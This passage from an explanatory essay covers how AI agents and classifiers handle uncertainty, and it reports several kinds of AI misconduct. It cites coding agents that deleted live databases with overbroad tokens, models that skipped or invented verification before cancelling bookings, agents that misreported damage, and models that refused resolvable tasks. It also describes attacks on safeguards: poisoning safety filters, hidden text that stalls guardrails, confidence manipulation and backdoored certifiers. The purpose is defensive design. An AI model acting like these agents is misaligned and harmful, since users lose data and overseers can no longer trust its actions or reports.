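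An agent should stop on half the tasks in this test, a far larger share than it would see in an office. If it should stop on only 10 tasks in 1,000, the strict instruction would make Claude Opus 4.7 stop needlessly on about 403 tasks instead of 186, and handle 1.4 more of the 10 problem tasks correctly. That is about 155 extra interruptions for each failure avoided, compared with about 19 for Gemini 3 Flash.

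It is worth accepting 155 interruptions to protect a company's only database, but not to avoid a badly formatted document. A developer can therefore leave out the strict instruction for reading and drafting, and add it when the agent has tools whose effects it can't undo.

Needless questions also cause alert fatigue, including questions the agent could have answered from the information it had. In one test case, a record was marked "disputed" next to two fields showing that the dispute was over. Nine of eleven models worked this out and finished the task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi refused.

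### Two databases deleted in 2026

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The database was hosted by Railway, which later suffered the Google Cloud outage described above. Railway published its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

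According to Abdelwahab, nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing it. It found a token, a kind of stored password, on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a single command to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, more than the work required. Railway's system deleted the volume at once.

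When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, its reply included the sentence "I guessed instead of verifying", as quoted by the Freedom of the Press Foundation. This may not be an accurate account, because a language model asked to explain a disaster writes a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. The record of the agent's commands is better evidence, and it shows no check of what the volume contained.

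Agents can also misreport the damage they cause. After Replit's coding agent wiped a database in 2025, the user told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. One command could erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. Railway eventually recovered all the data.

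A few weeks earlier, Alexey Grigorev, who runs a site that teaches data engineering, lost the live database behind his courses. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, a programming agent, and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers to match a written description. According to Fortune (2026), a small set-up mistake on a new laptop left the software unable to tell what was real and what was safe to delete. While trying to remove duplicates, Claude Code erased the working system, including years of course data. Grigorev later restored the database.

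Neither agent seems to have treated the situation as uncertain. Such accidents still happen with newer models. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July, and that backups saved only part of the data. Nobody has published the rate at which agents do this, so the cases show how the losses happen but not how likely they are.

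### Checks that the agent cannot skip

An instruction to verify before acting still leaves the model to decide whether to act. In one case that Liu and colleagues describe, the user told the agent not to cancel a booking unless the traveller's identity passed verification, but the verification tool was broken. Of seven models, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tried the tool, saw the errors and stopped. Three others got the same errors and cancelled anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check, and Claude Opus 4.7 made up its own check from the user's account record and then cancelled.

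Developers can move this rule out of the prompt and into the tool. The verify tool would issue a code for one traveller and one booking, valid for a few minutes, and the cancel tool would refuse to run without it. All five models that cancelled would then have failed harmlessly. The method also works when the model is confidently wrong, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But someone has to foresee which check each action needs, and a code proves only that the check passed, so the agent can still cancel a booking when it shouldn't if the verify tool tests the wrong thing.

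A dry run shows what an action would do before anything happens. Terraform's built-in "plan" step lists every change, and its "apply" step makes them. In the forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), which discusses an article by Grigorev, a commenter quotes him as saying that he let Claude Code run both steps "instead of going through the plan manually". Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, so he did not lack expertise. A dry run helps only if the second step waits for approval from a person, or from software that can reject the list.

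Some of that reading is easy to automate. A short program could refuse any plan that deletes a database, or more than ten items when the task was to add one. Such a limit might also have prevented the accident reported in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so software that empties a folder may follow the link and empty the linked folder too.

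Undo is the most forgiving protection because it works even after everyone has missed the mistake. Abdelwahab reports that Railway's website kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older route the agent used erased them immediately. That route also bypassed a feature for reviewing changes before they took effect. Designers had built these protections into the interface that people click through. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the route that programs use, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

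If an agent deletes something at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay runs out on Sunday evening, and the data are gone before anyone looks on Monday. A delay for business data should outlast the longest period when nobody is watching. A system can't really undo an email or a payment, but it can hold one in a queue for a few minutes before sending it.

Narrower access limits the damage, as the cap on MCAS did for the Boeing 737 MAX. With a token for the test system only, the agent at PocketOS could have sent the same command and been refused. Railway already offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to get a token gave users the broadest one.

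### Permission prompts

Many programming agents can ask their user before they run a command. This is the "ask" response from the water plant, and it has the same risk of automation bias. People who approve routine requests all day may approve a bad one too.

Suppose an agent asks the user to approve every command, 200 times a day, and one command every five days would destroy something. The user spends ten seconds on each request and catches a fifth of the destructive commands. The requests take 33 minutes a day, and a destructive command gets through about every six days. Now suppose the agent asks only about commands that nobody could undo, which come up five times a day. The user can spend two minutes on each and might catch four fifths of the destructive ones. The requests then take ten minutes a day, and a destructive command gets through every 25 days. The catch rates are guesses,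 and the second approach would let more destructive commands through if the software that sorts commands often mistook them for harmless ones. An undo feature makes the sorting easier because the agent doesn't need to ask about any action it covers.

The wording of an approval request matters as much as how often it appears. The command that deleted PocketOS's data identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits beginning "3d2c42fb". A user shown that command and an "Allow" button could not have told whether the volume held test data or the company's live records. A useful request would give the volume's name, when a customer last used it, and whether a backup exists elsewhere. Those facts should come from the hosting company's system rather than the agent, because an agent that has guessed wrongly about the volume will also describe it wrongly.

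The agent also needs a default for when the user is unavailable. Before a deletion, a payment or a message, waiting is nearly always right, and the agent can work on other parts of the task in the meantime. But waiting may do harm if the agent is already halfway through a change, for example if it has taken a website offline to update it. For changes like this, the agent should get approval before it starts and have a tested way to restore the old version if the user doesn't answer later questions.

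## Attacks that exploit the default

Most of the failures described so far were accidents, but an attacker who knows a system's default can try to trigger it or avoid triggering it, which undermines many of the earlier calculations. At the water plant, a conformal limit may keep wrongful disconnections to 1% of harmless sessions, but only while new sessions resemble the ones the engineers used for calibration. A saboteur who wants the pumps offline can make that limit fail by producing sessions unlike those.

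### Making a system block its own users

In the summer of 2023, a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, reports that the group was campaigning against the expansion of both companies' services. According to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), a car did not move until someone came to remove the cone, and the group did this dozens of times in a few months. One Saturday in July, a Mission Local reporter joined four members on bicycles, who met at about 9:30 p.m. and had reached their third and last car by 10:40.

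The cone was a real object on the hood, and stopping was a sensible response, so a better-calibrated model would probably have stopped too. The protesters exploited the fact that placing a cone takes seconds, while removing it requires someone to go to the car.

Many language model services use a safety filter, often another language model, to refuse requests that look harmful. These filters have a similar weakness, because an attacker can make them refuse harmless requests, although attackers usually try to get harmful ones through. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) tested this attack on harmless requests such as maths and programming questions. Adding about 30 characters of innocuous-looking text made one filter, Llama Guard 3, reject more than 97% of them. In another test, further training on 20 poisoned examples made a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of requests.

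Both attacks need access that an outsider doesn't normally have. In the first, the attacker has to alter the template that a user's software adds to every request, for example through phishing or a software flaw. The attacker could use the same access to break the program, but that would be easier to notice. With the altered template, the user sees ordinary refusals, and the provider sees a customer who keeps sending unsafe requests.

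### Staying below the threshold

At the water plant, where the cut-off threshold is 0.95, an intruder whose activity scores 0.9 causes only an alert and can carry on until the operator responds. When the engineers raise the threshold to prevent false positives, a careful intruder can do more without triggering the cut-off.

An attacker can keep a score low by spreading an attack out. *Probabilistic Modeling and Inference for Obfuscated Cyber Attack Sequences* (2018) gives the example of password guessing. A long run of failed log-ins is an obvious sign of an attack, but the same attempts made a few at a time can look normal.

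A system can catch an intruder who spreads the work over many sessions by adding up evidence over time. Suppose there are ten sessions, each showing activity that is three times as likely from an intruder as from a legitimate user. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability that one such session is malicious is only 0.0003, too low even to log. If the sessions are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the probability to 0.86, which is enough for an alert. But an engineer who spends a week on an unusual repair will also build up a high score.

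An attacker can also tamper with a model's confidence score. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, made small changes to images that lowered a classifier's confidence without changing its answer. On photographs of German road signs, one model's average confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.59, while its accuracy stayed at 97.2%. A car that acted on a sign only when its confidence was at least 0.9 would ignore many signs it had read correctly.

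Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For road signs with a starting confidence near 0.9, lowering it by ten percentage points took about 12 queries to the model on average, while raising it by a similar amount took about 98. Standard tools for spotting tampered images were often much worse at detecting these attacks than attacks that change the answer. Averaging the outputs of two different models gave only partial protection.

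### Turning the confidence score around

The most thorough recent test covers vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four of these models on three sets of questions, with 500 right and 500 wrong answers for each model and question set. They tried to lower the model's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones by altering the images. They changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 and rejected any change that altered a single character of the answer.

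They measured the result with the AUROC, here the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Before the attack, the median across seven ways of reading confidence was between 0.72 and 0.83. Afterwards it was 0.09 or lower for every model and question set, so the models were nearly always more confident when they were wrong. An attacker who didn't know which answers were right could still push the AUROC below 0.5, by lowering high scores and raising low ones. (Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on only two of the seven measures.)

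A simulated gate normally let through 10% of wrong answers. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one case, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, compared with 50% if every answer had been accepted. After adjustment for how often each model is normally wrong, an attack aimed at the gate made it worse than having no gate in all 12 combinations.

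A second model that checks the first one's answers seems an obvious defence. It worked only while the attacker couldn't get at it.

| What the attacker can do | Second model's average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.66 |
| Attack the first model only | 0.57 |
| Also query the second model for its scores | 0.48 |
| Also read the second model's internals | 0.29 |

Training a probe to resist the attack made it less informative. On one combination, a lightly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on clean images and 0.06 under attack. The most resistant version reached 0.39 under attack but only 0.63 on clean images.

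These attacks require full access to the model's internals and control of the image, so they mainly threaten systems built on models that anyone can download. An attack designed for one model did not work on another. Heavy image compression removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the attacker could move the score. The probes of two of the four models stayed above chance on long answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test methods that sample several answers, such as semantic entropy.

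Attackers can also manipulate the confidence that a language model states in words. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% by changing the prompt. The typical effect was smaller, and random word changes lowered confidence by 7.6 percentage points on average. These random changes also altered 42% of the answers that had been right. Most defences didn't help or made things worse, though the main tests used two older models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5.

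Newer defences help only partly. *CalCErt* (2026) calculates a guaranteed upper limit on how much small changes to a medical image can worsen calibration. This helps engineers judge how far to trust a confidence score, but it doesn't correct the score. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains classifiers that can abstain so that their uncertainty estimates stay reliable under attack. Training them only to keep their answers right can make those estimates a worse guide to their errors.

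Defenders can also randomise the scores so that an attacker learns less from each query. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) acknowledges that this distorts confidence, which matters in applications that depend on it. A system could avoid some of that harm by using the original score in its own gate and showing outsiders only the randomised one. An attacker could still learn something from which actions the gate allows.

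### Burying the real alert

An attacker who can't avoid an alert can hide it among false ones. *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008) describes how attackers send traffic that imitates intrusions until the detector starts losing alerts or analysts can no longer pick out the real attack. Tools that automated this were already available then.

Suppose the plant's operators normally get 20 alerts a day and can review no more than that. If an attacker adds 480 false alerts and the operators pick 20 of the 500 at random, the chance that they review a given real alert falls from 100% to 4%. Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first helps only if the false ones score lower, which the attacker will try to prevent.

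Many security teams are overloaded even without an attacker's help. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company's security centre receives more than 17,000 alerts a week, over half of them considered false. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert or reading only the most severe, and skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. A week of false alerts might therefore lead a team to write a rule that hides a real attack the following week.

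*Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) proposes limiting how many alerts reach the operator during a flood while trying to keep those that fit a known sequence of attack steps. This defence can't protect alerts that belong to a sequence nobody has described. *RADAMS* (2021) treats a flood as an attack on human attention and selects alerts according to how much operators can take in.

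An attacker can overload a fallback by triggering it on many cases at once. Some systems use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that small changes to an input could not have changed the model's answer. If the certifier finds no proof, the model abstains and the case goes to a fallback, which may be a person. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed that poisoning 1% of the training data could reduce the share of answers with a proof by up to 95 percentage points when inputs contained a hidden trigger. The attacker can then choose when to send nearly every case to the fallback, much as the San Francisco blackout made Waymo's cars turn to its remote staff all at once. Existing defences against hidden triggers had little or no effect.

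### Failing open or closed under attack

An attacker who can keep a check from finishing in time can get unchecked actions through if the system fails open, or block its legitimate work if it fails closed. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both defaults with an agent on a simulated shopping site. A second language model, called a guardrail, reviewed each action before the agent took it. Hidden text on the site's pages made the guardrail reason at much greater length than usual.

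| Condition | Tasks completed | Average review time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then allow | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then block | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds |

When the default was to allow actions, the agent entered payment details and submitted an order during a task in which 10 of 11 steps had timed out. When the default was to block them, the system stopped 34 of 55 actions. Each condition had only ten tasks, so differences of one or two completed tasks mean little. In a separate test, one poisoned input kept a shared guardrail busy for more than 12 minutes, and harmless agents had to wait about two minutes. Filters for malicious text missed the attack, and more capable guardrails could get stuck for longer.

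Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whichever default the operator chooses. That is true of a single default for every action, but blocking a legitimate action and allowing a malicious one do different amounts of harm. Suppose a needless block does 5 units of harm, a malicious payment 500 and a malicious product search 1. By the two-option rule, the system should block a payment when the probability of an attack is above 5/505, or about 1%, and a search only when it is above 5/6, or about 83%. Payments should therefore fail closed and searches fail open. No review timed out when the site was clean, so a timeout is evidence of an attack, which strengthens the case for blocking payments.

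A simpler check could take over when the guardrail runs out of time. For example, a fixed rule might allow purchases below $50 from shops the user has bought from before. Such a rule would lack a language model's ability to judge context, but text on a web page couldn't make it run for 12 minutes.

### Operators who claim to be unsure

The organisation that runs a system can also abuse its default. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could lead to a discrimination case, so the lender trains its model to be unsure about them, then sends them to a long and demanding manual review, hoping they give up. Regulators see few rejections and a model that appears cautious.

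Rabanser and colleagues call the technique Mirage. For ordinary applicants, the model trains in the usual way. For the targeted group, training pushes the probability of the right answer towards

ε + (1 − ε) / C

where C is the number of possible answers and ε is a small number that the lender chooses. With two answers (the applicant will repay or won't) and ε at 0.2, the target is 0.2 + 0.8 / 2 = 0.6. The model still gives the right answer, so the lender still knows who would repay, but a gate that requires 0.9 will refer every applicant with that score.

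The table shows three of the tests. An auditor who checked only accuracy would find almost nothing.

| Prediction | Group targeted | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 |
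| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 |

Calibration gives the lender away, because the model is right far more often about the targeted group than its scores imply. The proposed audit, Confidential Guardian, uses this:

1. The auditor supplies a set of reference cases with known outcomes.
2. The lender commits cryptographically to one model, so it can't swap in an honest one halfway through the audit.
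3. The lender runs the model on the reference cases and sorts the scores into bins.
4. It then proves that the calibration error in every bin is below a public limit. The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the result is correct without revealing the model.

Checking every bin matters because the overall ECE for loans was only 0.029, which many auditors would accept, while the error in the bin that Mirage targeted was 0.11. Even 0.11 may understate the problem, since that bin can also contain applicants for whom low confidence was warranted. The model classified 94% of the targeted group correctly, so scores near 0.6 for that group alone would give a gap of about 0.34 between accuracy and confidence.

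The audit is practical for small models. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per loan applicant, or seven minutes for 1,000. For the age model it took about 333 seconds per photograph, or nearly four days for 1,000.

The reference cases must include enough people from the targeted group, and an auditor may not know which group that is. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those people from the reference data, Mirage became much harder to detect. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. A lender could also pass the audit without manipulating its model and still treat doubtful cases unfairly, for example by making some applicants wait months for a review. Regulators could check for that by requiring lenders to report referral rates and waiting times by group.

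### Limiting what an attacker can gain

Designers can't keep a default secret for long, since anyone can watch what a stopped taxi does, but they can make it less useful to an attacker. The measures below are supported more by reasoning than by tests against real adversaries. Most improve protection against either intruders or saboteurs but somewhat weaken it against the other.

The cap of three automatic disconnections an hour, suggested earlier for faulty updates, is weaker against sabotage. A saboteur could disconnect 24 of the plant's 200 controllers during an eight-hour night if nobody reconnected them. The engineers should also cap the number disconnected at any one time, and never let the software disconnect both a pump and its backup.

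Independent signals have to be chosen carefully because an attacker can target several sensors at once. If the plant disconnects a controller only when two signals agree, an attacker who wants to trigger the disconnection has to fake both, but one who wants to prevent it has to suppress only one. If either signal is enough, faking one triggers the disconnection, and preventing it requires suppressing both. The second signal should therefore come from a source the attacker can't easily reach. Someone who has broken into the plant's network can send false traffic, but would find it harder to change the reading on a chlorine meter that isn't connected to that network.

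If automatic blocks expire, a saboteur has to keep triggering them, which gives staff more chances to trace the source. But someone who triggers a new five-minute block every five minutes can keep the controller disconnected indefinitely. After the second block in an hour, the software could reconnect the controller with its dosing limits locked and let the operator decide what to do next. An intruder who had waited for the block to expire could then get back in but couldn't change the dose. Expiry doesn't help a taxi with a cone on its hood, because the cone is still there when the block ends.

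Finally, engineers can set an alarm for sudden changes in how often a system abstains. Suppose the plant's software averages 20 referrals a day to the operator. If the daily number varies only by chance, it will exceed 33 about once a year, so engineers should investigate a day with 60. Real referrals tend to come in clusters, so the alarm would need a somewhat higher limit. A sudden fall also matters, because someone may be inflating the scores. Engineers should compare each day with a fixed reference period as well as with the previous month, or an attacker could raise the rate gradually without setting off the alarm.

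A low-confidence alarm should call a person and leave the plant running. If it shut the plant down automatically, a saboteur could disrupt operations just by repeatedly lowering the software's confidence.
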